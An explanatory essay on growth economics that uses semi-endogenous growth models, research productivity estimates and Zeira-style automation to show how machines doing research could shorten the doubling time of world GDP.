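# Compute, human capital and economic growth: how AI could shorten the doubling time of world GDP

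## How fast does the world economy double, and what does growth depend on?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Output can rise because more people are working, because they have more equipment or schooling, or because someone has found a better way to make things. Economists who study the very long run put most weight on finding better ways to make things. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews theories in which lasting growth in income per person comes from new ideas, and so depends on how many people are looking for them. That number rises slowly because each new researcher takes about two decades to raise and educate.

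Artificial intelligence (AI) may loosen this dependence on people. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, an economy could expand research by building more computers, which takes far less time than raising and training people. Jones presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and economists disagree about whether growth would speed up and, if so, by how much.

History gives one reason to take the possibility seriously. According to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, growth sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years, and a simple feedback loop can explain why. New ideas raised output, the extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth has been roughly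 constant since about 1900. The early figures are rough reconstructions, because nobody kept national accounts for most of this period. Still, the argument suggests that AI could restart the loop, because a richer economy buys more machines even though it no longer raises more children.

### Output and what goes into it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. A loaf sold by a bakery is a final good, but the flour in it isn't counted separately because the price of the loaf already covers it. World GDP is the sum of every country's GDP. GDP per person is GDP divided by population, and Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive measure of people's average income.

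Total GDP and GDP per person can grow at quite different rates. If the number of bakers in a town and its population both grow by 10%, total bread output rises by 10% but bread per person stays the same. The growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of output per person plus the growth rate of population.

The same bakery can illustrate the inputs to production. Labour is the hours that the staff work. Capital is the things people made earlier that now help to make something else, such as the oven, the building and the delivery van. Human capital is what the head baker knows about dough, such as how to tell when it has risen enough. This knowledge makes her more productive, but a new colleague has to learn it before he can use it. The recipe is an idea. Once somebody has written it down, every bakery in the world can follow it at the same time without taking it away from the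 first.

Economists call a good nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, and rival if one person's use keeps others from using it. In Jones's example, an employer who wants to make a million workers more productive by giving each a computer needs a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program only has to be invented once for all of them to use it. Average income therefore depends on capital per person but on the total number of ideas.

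Ideas are hard to count, so economists often infer the stock of ideas from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. If the bakery produces five percent more loaves this year with the same oven, staff and hours, the extra loaves count as a rise in TFP. But TFP also reflects things other than ideas. It declined for two decades in Italy and Spain, though neither country had lost knowledge. Jones attributes the decline to misallocation, meaning that workers and capital were in the wrong places.

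GDP also doesn't capture everything of value, and it may miss the benefits of free services such as search engines and social networks. In the United States, private-business TFP grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year afterwards. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, doubts that unmeasured free services account for this slowdown, because it was sharper in manufacturing, which economists usually regard as the best-measured sector. TFP growth in manufacturing fell from 1.6 percent to 0.4 percent. Similar doubts about what the statistics miss will apply to AI if many of its benefits reach people free of charge.

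### Why compute is capital that does the work of human capital

Compute is the amount of computing power available, and it depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A laptop that takes an hour to process a home video can process two in two hours, and two such laptops can process both in one hour. Better software gets more done on the same chips. Effective compute includes this effect and is calculated by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the software.

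In most respects compute is ordinary capital. A firm can buy it, accumulate it and write it off as it ages, and a chip that is busy with one job can't be used for another. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, therefore call it "computational capital". They found that computer vision research using deep learning, the method behind most current AI, was significantly more capital-intensive than almost all other research and development in the United States.

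Unlike an oven, compute can do some work that used to require a trained person. A company that wants ten times as much translation from human translators must find ten times as many people who have spent years learning the languages, because each translator's skill stays in that translator's head. With a translation program, the company can copy the program at almost no cost and pay for ten times the computing time. The skill, which is nonrival like a recipe, is now separate from the capacity to use it, which is rival like an oven. The skill may be very expensive to produce the first time, but after that only the supply of compute limits how much of it the company can use at once.

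Whether research will follow the same path as translation is a separate question, and so far computers have mostly served as tools. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research to a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. It puts computing resources where the formula normally has capital. The best-fitting power is 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour, so ten percent more compute alone raised research output by about two percent, while ten percent more labour raised it by about eight. But people did nearly all of the thinking in those decades, so the fitted formula cannot settle what happens once machines take over part of it.

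The compute used to train AI models has been growing much faster than world population. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this compute has been doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year. At its recent growth rate of somewhat under one percent a year, world population would take more than 70 years to double. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth of machine input, because training is only one use of the world's chips, and training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for as long as companies keep spending more on training. The essay also points out that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain.

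Steam engines, electricity and semiconductors all took over work that people had done, but Jones observes that none of them raised growth in American income per person above its long-run trend. He suggests that the trend may have continued because a new general-purpose technology arrived every few decades. If so, AI could be the next such technology and sustain the trend without raising growth above it.

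### Doubling time

Growth rates are awkward to picture, and much of the discussion of AI uses doubling times instead. The doubling time is the number of years an economy needs to double in size at a constant growth rate. Suppose output starts at Y₀ and grows continuously at rate g. After t years it is Y₀e^(gt). Output has doubled at the time T for which e^(gT) = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

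T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

Dividing 69.3 by the annual growth rate in percent gives the doubling time in years. Many people use 70 because it makes the mental arithmetic easier. Jones uses 70 for Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between the 1970s and the 2010s. Dividing 70 by 2 gives growth of 35 percent a year.

| Growth rate (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) | Size after 38 years (today = 1) |
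|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 34.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 45 |
| 30 | 2.3 | about 89,000 |

Statistical offices publish growth as the change from one year to the next, which differs slightly from the continuous rate. If the published rate is r, the continuous rate is ln(1 + r). Converting to the continuous rate raises the calculated doubling time only from 23.1 to 23.4 years at 3 percent growth, and from 2.3 to 2.6 years at 30 percent.

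Because the growth rate is in the denominator, a given increase in growth shortens the doubling time much more in a slow economy. Going from 1 to 2 percent takes about 35 years off the doubling time, while going from 10 to 11 percent takes off about seven months. Economists usually call growth explosive when it exceeds 30 percent a year. Sustaining such growth for 38 years, as in the last row of the table, would multiply output by a factor that is hard to connect with any physical economy. A doubling time of two or three years therefore describes how fast an economy is growing at some moment, not how long that pace will last.

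### Where 38 years comes from, and what it measures

A convenient starting value for the world economy's current doubling time is 38 years. This figure has no traceable published source, so it is best treated as equivalent to growth of 1.8 percent a year, which can be compared with growth statistics.

The comparison depends on which world growth rate is used. Adding up countries' output requires a common currency. One method converts national figures at market exchange rates. Another uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. A haircut costs much less in Delhi than in Zurich, for example, and PPP values the two haircuts more similarly. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at 118 trillion dollars by the first method and 210 trillion by the second. The choice also affects the growth rate, since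 PPP gives more weight to poorer countries, which have been growing faster. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9 percent at market exchange rates and 3.5 percent with PPP weights.

According to the IMF's latest figures, from October 2026, world output at PPP grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). War in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, are slowing growth this year, while a boom in AI investment is supporting it. Countries that make AI hardware are growing because customers are buying it, as would happen with any product in great demand, so the boom is little evidence of whether AI is producing ideas, the mechanism described above.

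These are all rates of total growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) puts growth in output per person at an average of 1.8 percent a year for 2008–17 and 2.5 percent for 2025, and forecasts 2.3 percent for 2027. Single years can be very misleading, since output per person fell by 3.9 percent in the pandemic year of 2020 and rose by 5.7 percent in 2021. Averaging the IMF's yearly rates from 2018 to 2025 gives about 2.0 percent per person and 3.0 percent in total.

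| World growth | Period | Percent a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, PPP | 2018–25 average | 3.0 | 23.1 |
| Total, PPP | 2025 | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| Total, PPP | 2026 forecast | 3.1 | 22.4 |
| Total, market exchange rates | 2025 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Total, market exchange rates | 2026 forecast | 2.5 | 27.7 |
| Per person, PPP | 2008–17 average | 1.8 | 38.5 |
| Per person, PPP | 2018–25 average | 2.0 | 34.7 |
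| Per person, PPP | 2025 | 2.5 | 27.7 |

A doubling time of 38 years is close to that of world output per person, and almost exactly matches the IMF's average for 2008–17, a rather slow decade because it began with the global financial crisis. It is much too long for total world GDP, which currently doubles in between 20 and 28 years. Anyone who compared a forecast of total GDP doubling in 23 years with a baseline of 38 would appear to have found a large acceleration, when the forecast only continues the growth of the past eight years. Official projections do not show an acceleration either, with the IMF expecting total growth of 3.1 percent in 2031.

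The baseline is also close to the long-run American rate. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Jones, doubling every 35 years and rising roughly twentyfold in all. But American growth came largely from new knowledge, while world growth also includes a great deal of catching up, as poorer countries adopt methods that already exist elsewhere. According to the IMF, output per person in 2008–17 grew by 7.7 percent a year in China and 5.3 percent in India, but by only 0.8 percent in the advanced economies, a pace at which doubling takes 87 years.

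## Why has growth depended on people and their skills?

Once a country has caught up with the methods used elsewhere, its growth depends on new ideas, and so far finding them has needed people. Jones sets out a small model of this dependence, which economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth in the model is endogenous because it comes from ideas that people in the economy discover, but only semi-endogenous because its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model does not explain.

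### People, ideas and output

Everybody in the model works either at making goods or at finding ideas. The output of goods is

Y = A^σ · L,

where A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of people making goods, and σ (sigma) measures how much ideas matter to production. Suppose a company wants to make twice as many chairs. It can build an identical factory next door and hire an identical set of workers, and output will double. It doesn't need a second design for the chair. Doubling the workers and their equipment therefore doubles output with no new ideas at all, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Jones credits the argument to Paul Romer, who received a Nobel Prize for his work on ideas in 2018.

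Income per person, which is output divided by population, is proportional to A^σ. Jones's lecture slides, *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023), compare this with Robert Solow's older growth model, in which income per person depends on capital per person raised to some power. The power could be the same in both models, but a larger population leaves less capital for each person without reducing A. It can also increase A, because more people are looking for ideas.

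The second equation describes that search:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

R is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If two laboratories develop the same vaccine, the world gets only one vaccine from their combined work. Because of such duplication, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, so λ is below 1. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas as that stock grows.

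The long-run growth rate takes only a few more lines. Assume that a fixed share of the population does research, so that R grows at the same rate as the population, n. On a balanced growth path every quantity grows at a constant rate. Call the constant growth rate of A on this path g. Since g doesn't change, R^λ · A^(−β) can't change either. But R^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. These cancel only if

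λn = βg, which means g = λn/β.

Income per person is proportional to A^σ and so grows σ times as fast as A:

long-run growth of income per person = λσn/β.

Jones writes γ (gamma) for λσ/β, the overall degree of increasing returns, so income per person grows at the rate γn, where n is the population growth rate. He uses a γ of one-third for the United States. With that value and population growth of 1 percent a year, income per person grows by about 0.33 percent a year and doubles in about 208 years.

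With a constant number of researchers, incomes would still rise without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. Keeping the percentage steady takes a growing number of researchers. Moving a larger share of the population into research raises the level of income permanently, but it speeds up growth only while the economy adjusts. How long the adjustment takes depends on β. If ideas are growing at 2 percent a year and the long-run rate is 1 percent, growth slows to 1.5 percent in 14 years when β is 3, and in 203 years when β is 0.2.

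A country's growth depends on the population of all the countries whose researchers produce ideas, so its growth rate need not follow its own birth rate. Jones points out that Luxembourg and Singapore, for example, rely mostly on ideas from elsewhere.

### How much harder ideas are getting to find

Around 1990, Romer and others built the first models of this kind and set β to zero. A fixed number of researchers could then raise productivity by the same percentage every year forever, so growth did not need a growing population. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers and called the result research productivity. If β were zero, growth would have risen along with research. Since the 1930s, the number of researchers in the United States has grown many times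 over, while TFP growth has been stable or falling.

Some theorists suggested that economy-wide evidence of this sort might be explained by the number of products rising along with the number of researchers, so that each product gets as much research as before and improves as fast as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single technologies, where that explanation doesn't apply.

Their best-known case is Moore's Law. By the 2010s it took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the number of transistors on a chip growing at the same 35 percent a year. Research effort on chips grew by 7 percent a year, doubling about once a decade. Rearranging the formula above gives β as λ times the growth rate of research, divided by the growth rate of A. With λ equal to 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2.

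The 18-fold increase in necessary effort implies a low β, because transistor counts doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2010 and each doubling raised the effort by only about 15 percent. For the American economy as a whole, the data fit a β of about 3, which means that each time productivity doubles, the same percentage gain takes eight times as many researchers.

| | β | Increase in research effort needed after each doubling of productivity (λ = 1) |
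|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's Law) | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 8 times |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times |

The estimates depend on how much effort researchers duplicate. If λ is three-quarters instead of 1, β for the whole economy is about 2. But long-run growth depends on the ratio of λ to β, so γ stays close to one-third.

Economists still dispute whether the whole-economy figure measures the difficulty of finding ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The decline in firms' growth came from the part that patents did not explain. The Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting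 Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

If Fort and colleagues are right, a β of 3 is too high, because part of the slowdown attributed to a problem in research began elsewhere. But a patent can cover a trivial change or a major one, so patent counts are a rough measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues' criticism applies less to the estimates for chips and crops, because those rest on transistor counts and yields per acre, which don't depend on how well a firm sells its products.

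### Why better-educated people cannot replace more people

Better researchers might sustain growth without the need for ever more of them. By the usual estimates, a year of schooling raises a person's output by 5 to 7 percent. The average American had 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century. At 5 percent per year of schooling, the extra nine years would have raised output per worker by roughly 55 percent.

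To repeat that gain in this century, the average person would have to stay in school for 22 years, and in the next century for 31. Schooling has to stop rising at some point because lives are finite. People then keep the productivity they have already gained, but education adds nothing more to growth. The same is true of researchers, because each generation has to learn its skills afresh, even though it inherits the ideas of earlier ones. Twenty years of education may make a researcher twice as productive as someone without any, but if every generation gets twenty years, education makes no generation more productive than the last.

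In 1988 Robert Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, reached the opposite result. He showed that human capital alone could drive growth forever, with no new technology. People in his model divide their time between working and learning, and a person's skill, h, changes according to

rate of change of h = h^ζ · G,

where G is larger the more time the person spends learning. Lucas wrote that "everything hinges" on how one specifies this step. Dividing both sides by h gives the percentage growth of skill, h^(ζ−1) · G. If ζ (zeta) is below 1, the first factor shrinks as skill accumulates, and growth dies out no matter how hard people study. Lucas set ζ to exactly 1. The first factor then disappears, and a year of study adds the same percentage to anyone's skill, however much that person already knows.

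People learn fast when they are young and more slowly later, which suggests that ζ is below 1. Lucas replied that older people have fewer years left to use a new skill, so they would study less even if learning got no harder. He could point to Sherwin Rosen's earlier finding that data on individual earnings were consistent with ζ = 1. But those data cover only single lifetimes, and Lucas acknowledged that to keep growth going across generations, one also has to assume that each new member of a family starts with skill in proportion to what the older members have reached.

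Jones sees essentially no evidence for this. It would imply that if Anna's parents have twice as much human capital as Ben's, Anna learns twice as much as Ben in every hour of school. Countries with more education would also grow permanently faster, and the long rise in American schooling should have pushed up the country's growth rate throughout the twentieth century, but it did not. Romer similarly objected that human capital that grows without bound seems quite different from anything economists measure, such as years of schooling or training on the job.

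Part of this criticism also applies to Jones, because his model depends on something that grows in proportion to its own size, namely population. He answers that population growth is a historical fact, and that living things do multiply this way, as when one cell becomes two and two become four. Coefficient Giving thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains recent steady economic growth. But it doubts that population will keep growing at a constant rate until 2100, and the United Nations projects a marked slowdown.

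### Where American growth since 1950 came from

In Jones's model, all growth in income per person comes from population growth in the very long run. But population growth accounts for only a small part of US growth in income per person over the past 75 years, because several other things were also changing. Jones divides the average growth of about 2 percent a year since 1950 as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
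|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Population growth thus explains somewhat under a fifth of the total. Capital does not appear because it grew in step with output.

Better allocation means more people ended up in jobs that suited their abilities. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary. White men held 94 percent of jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960, and 60 percent in 2010. Jones takes his 0.3 points from a study of this change, but notes that other researchers have found allocation in American manufacturing getting worse.

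The figures for research and population are even less certain. After subtracting everything else, Jones attributes the remaining one percentage point of annual growth to new ideas. He assumes that γ is one-third and that the labour force grew by 1 percent a year, which assigns a third of a point to population growth and two-thirds to a rising share of people in research. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Official statistics miss much research, including most of the work of starting a new company, so the true share of people in research may have risen by less. If that share had not risen at all, γ would have to be 1 to fit the same data, and long-run growth would be 1 percent a year instead of about 0.3.

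Under either assumption, growth slows eventually, because every item in the table except population growth has a ceiling. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but people born since then seem to be getting slightly less. Neither the share of people in work nor the share in research can go above 100 percent. Allocation can't improve once everybody has the job they do best. After these sources run out, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain in Jones's figures, and the doubling time of American income per person would go from 35 years to more than 200.

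Growth in research effort may already be slowing. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, with growth of 3.2 percent a year before 2003 and 3.0 percent after. The Chinese figures are hard to weigh because some of that research is catching up with what others already know.

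The world could also have many more researchers. It has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many people there who might have become inventors never had the education or opportunity. Jones calculates that if the number of researchers rose threefold or sevenfold as the world develops, incomes would eventually be 44 or 91 percent higher, assuming γ is one-third. If half of that gain came within a century, it could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next century.

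### When more output meant more people

The model above treats population growth as independent of income, but for most of history a feedback loop connected the two. A better plough, for example, would make a village richer for a while. Then its population would grow, more people would share the same land, and income per person would drop back to where it had been. The plough's lasting effect was a larger population, which would come up with the next idea sooner.

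Whether this feedback speeds up growth depends partly on θ (theta), the importance of land in production. Income per person is A^σ · L^(−θ), so it falls as the land gets more crowded. If population always grows until income is back at subsistence, then L is proportional to A^(σ/θ). If the number of people looking for ideas is also proportional to the whole population, the idea equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λσ/θ − β). The exponent is positive if γ is greater than θ, and each new idea then makes the next percentage gain come faster. If θ is greater, growth slows down. With the modern American γ of one-third, growth would speed up only if θ were below one-third, though nobody knows whether ideas got harder to find at the same rate among early farmers.

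The long record of world output looks like feedback of this sort. In the series that Coefficient Giving uses, annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE (a doubling time of about 2,300 years), 0.3 percent in 1400 (about 230 years) and 3 percent shortly after 1900 (about 23 years). The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second took five hundred. A simple curve fits the whole series well, but extending it forward gives infinite output by 2047, so something in the process has to change before then.

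According to Coefficient Giving, the fall in birth rates from about 1880 was such a change, because extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number. Jones's accounting suggests that American growth stayed steady afterwards instead of slowing because schooling and the share of people in research kept rising for another century.

The economist Michael Kremer found further evidence for the feedback in five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE is the same as their ranking by technology in 1500. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but it could have another cause. Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, and that alone might explain why farming came later to Australia.

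Most economists who study the very long run instead think that growth stepped up once, around the Industrial Revolution, as the structure of the economy changed. The ancient figures are too uncertain to rule this out. Growth seems to have risen throughout the years from 1500 to 1900, but a single slow step would look much the same. David Roodman built a feedback model, fitted it to the data, and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than it predicted. Coefficient Giving concludes that the feedback probably mattered a great deal but does not explain everything. If a single step describes the past better, there is less historical reason to expect a new feedback loop to speed growth up again. But anyone who rules out another step would still have to explain why steps have happened before and won't happen again.

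### What happens if the population shrinks

A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, observes that rich countries are already below this rate and considers what happens if the whole world follows. Between 2015 and 2020, the average number of children per woman was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. It was still 2.5 for the world and 2.2 for India, but both had been falling sharply.

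Suppose that the number of researchers shrinks along with the population at a constant rate η (eta). Some people are still finding ideas every year, but there are fewer of them each time, and their discoveries add up to a finite total. The stock of ideas rises towards a limit,

A* = A₀ · (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β),

where A₀ is today's stock and g₀ its present growth rate. Income per person levels off as well, while the population heads towards zero. Jones calls this the empty planet result. If ideas now grow by 1 percent a year, the population falls by 1 percent a year and β is 2 or 3, income per person ends up only 60 to 90 percent higher than today. The economy would cover half of the distance to the limit on ideas in about 50 to 75 years. Jones gives 85 to 133 years, which matches a population falling by half a percent a year.

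Even if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), a shrinking population causes income per person to stop rising at about 2.7 times its present level. With a constant population, incomes would rise without limit, though ever more slowly. In these models, a small difference in long-run average family size, such as 1.9 children rather than 2.2, therefore determines whether living standards eventually stop growing.

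A shrinking population would have more machines per person only if it fell faster than machines wear out. Capital typically loses 3 to 5 percent of its value a year or more, while the population might shrink by perhaps 1 percent. Birth rates could also recover, since groups that have many children become a larger part of the population over time. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, whose women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Governments may also try to raise birth rates, but Jones finds that if a society waits too long, even the best possible policy from then on can leave it stuck with a shrinking population.

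The model may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that knowledge is never lost. Kremer noted that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, and that the small population of Flinders Island died out. He thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, but he was not considering a shrinking world population.

A shrinking population could offset its decline for a time by moving a larger share of its people into research. With a β of 3 and no duplicated effort, the number of researchers must grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1 percent. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, the share of people doing research would have to rise by about 4 percent a year. Starting from one or two people in a thousand, that share would reach 5 percent in a little under 90 years and include everyone by about year 160, after which any further growth in research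 would have to come from machines.

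## What happens to growth when machines replace researchers?

Once an economy has moved everyone it can into research, it needs machines to expand research further. Jones works out what would follow by taking a 1998 model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira, which concerns the production of goods, and applying it to the production of ideas.

### Zeira's model of automation

Making anything takes several tasks. For a chair they might be sawing, sanding, assembly and varnishing. Output in the model is

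Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ,

where X₁ is the amount of work that goes into task 1, and the powers α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. Each power measures how important its task is. If sawing has a power of 0.3, ten percent more sawing raises output by about three percent. People do every task at first. Once somebody has automated a task, a unit of capital can do as much of it as a unit of labour.

If firms have plenty of capital and use it where it does the most good, the formula reduces to

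Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

apart from an unimportant constant. K is capital, L is labour, and α is the sum of the powers of the automated tasks. If machines do the sawing and the sanding, and these have powers of 0.3 and 0.2, then α is 0.5.

A higher α speeds up growth because an economy can accumulate machines. Suppose better designs raise A by 1 percent. Output rises by 1 percent, and since firms invest a fixed share of output, they eventually own 1 percent more capital. The extra capital raises output by a further α percent, which pays for still more capital, and so on. The rounds add up to 1 + α + α² + …, which equals 1/(1−α). If A grows at the rate g, income per person therefore grows at the rate

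g/(1−α).

With g at 1.2 percent a year and machines doing a third of the work, income per person grows by 1.8 percent a year and doubles in about 38 years. If machines did two-thirds of the work, it would grow by 3.6 percent and double in 19 years.

In this model α is also capital's share of national income, so automation should have raised both growth and capital's share. Yet both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, despite assembly lines, forklifts and computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. That rise in α would have made growth three and a half times as fast. Growth did not speed up, and capital's share rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Jones and Tonetti got their task shares by querying ChatGPT, a method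 they call "heroic", but a much smaller rise in automation would also contradict the formula.

Economists have suggested two ways to fix the model. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that people may invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep α steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead drop Zeira's assumption about how easily one task can replace another. He assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so a chair maker could always make up for too little varnishing by doing enough extra sawing. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that people still do can hold back everything else. Jones's results for research keep Zeira's assumption, so they leave out this limit.

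### Putting machines into the search for ideas

Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers already do research tasks that people once did by hand or could not do at all. To include them, Jones puts capital into the idea equation alongside researchers:

growth rate of A = K^α · R^(1−α) · A^(−β).

Here α is the share of research tasks that machines perform. Jones leaves out duplicated effort, so λ is 1. He also assumes that only people make goods, so output is A times the number of workers.

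In the long run capital grows in step with output, which makes K proportional to A · L, where L is now the population. The number of researchers is a fixed share of L. Putting both into the equation gives

growth rate of A = κ · L · A^(α−β),

where κ (kappa) is a constant. On a balanced growth path the left side doesn't change, so the growth of L has to cancel the change in A^(α−β). That requires n = (β − α)g, and so

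g = n/(β − α).

Without machines, α is zero and the formula is the same as before. With machines, a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas still makes the next percentage gain β percent harder, but it also raises output, and therefore capital, by 1 percent, which adds α percent to research effort. Population growth only has to make up the difference between β and α. This restores part of the feedback that, according to Coefficient Giving, sped up growth while people, machines and technology all increased with output.

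GDP doubles in 38 years, as in the baseline, if population grows by 0.5 percent a year and β − α is 0.38. Ideas then grow by 0.5/0.38, or 1.3 percent a year, and GDP grows with both ideas and population, at 1.8 percent. If β is two-thirds, the value Jones uses to illustrate his model, machines would already do about 29 percent of research.

| Share of research by machines (α), if β is 2/3 | β − α | Growth of ideas (percent a year) | Growth of GDP (percent a year) | Doubling time of GDP (years) |
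|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 30 |
| 0.49 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 0.64 | 0.03 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 0 | no balanced path | no balanced path | – |

Raising α by 0.2 shortens the doubling time to about 21 years, and raising it by 0.3 shortens it to about 10. Each equal increase in automation raises growth by more than the last, because β − α is in the denominator and approaches zero.

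The starting values are chosen to reproduce the baseline and are not estimates. The results also depend on what the 38-year doubling time measures. If income per person takes 38 years to double, which is closer to the actual figures, β − α has to start at 0.28. Raising α by 0.2 then cuts that doubling time to about 11 years.

All of these are growth rates on a balanced path, which an economy can take a long time to reach. If α rises from 0.29 to 0.49 while ideas are still growing at 1.3 percent a year, Jones's formula implies that growth in ideas would take about 230 years to get halfway to its new rate of 2.8 percent. A rise in α could also speed up growth at once, if machines are so cheap that much more work goes into the newly automated tasks than people could do. The formula for balanced growth leaves out that effect.

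As long as α is below β, machines multiply the effect of population growth but cannot replace it. If the population growth rate, n, falls by half, the long-run growth of ideas also falls by half, regardless of what machines do.

### When α reaches β

When α = β, the two effects of a discovery cancel. The growth rate of ideas is then κ · L, so a constant population can sustain constant growth, and a growing population makes growth speed up forever. When α is greater than β, each discovery makes the next percentage gain come sooner. Ideas and incomes then reach infinity in finite time, which economists call a singularity. If β is two-thirds, machines need to do only a little over two-thirds of research for this to happen.

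A finite time can still be a long one. Aghion and colleagues solve an equation of the same form. If population is constant and capital keeps pace with output, their solution puts the singularity

1/((α − β) · g₀)

years away, where g₀ is the growth rate of ideas at the start. Take a β of two-thirds, complete automation of research and initial growth of 2 percent a year. Growth then reaches 4 percent after 75 years, 8 percent after about 112 and infinity after 150. If α were only 0.05 above β, the wait would be a thousand years. Crossing the threshold thus changes the direction in which growth is heading, but growth may stay ordinary for generations unless the switch to machines also gives research a large initial push.

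### What a β of 3 does to the result

Jones's figure of two-thirds is an illustration, but his estimate of β for the whole American economy is about 3. Because α is a share, it can't be greater than 1, so β − α would still be 2 even if machines did all research. Automating research alone would therefore never reach the threshold.

With a β of 3 and population growth of 0.5 percent a year, replacing every researcher with machines raises GDP growth from 0.67 to 0.75 percent a year, which shortens the doubling time from 104 years to 92. The starting point is 104 years rather than the earlier 38 because a β of 3 implies that most recent growth came from temporary sources, such as more schooling. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a review, reaches the same result by a slightly different method. It finds that automating research alone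 raises long-run growth in income per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1 percent a year, income per person would double in 139 years instead of 208.

They still expect a burst of faster growth on the way, because a large amount of capital could move into research once machines can do researchers' work. Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 1 percent a year, and research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. Growth in ideas jumps to 10 percent a year. But ideas also get harder to find, and with a β of 3, growth falls to 2.5 percent after ten years and returns to 1 percent after thirty. By then the stock of ideas has slightly more than doubled. Further increases in research effort would prolong the burst.

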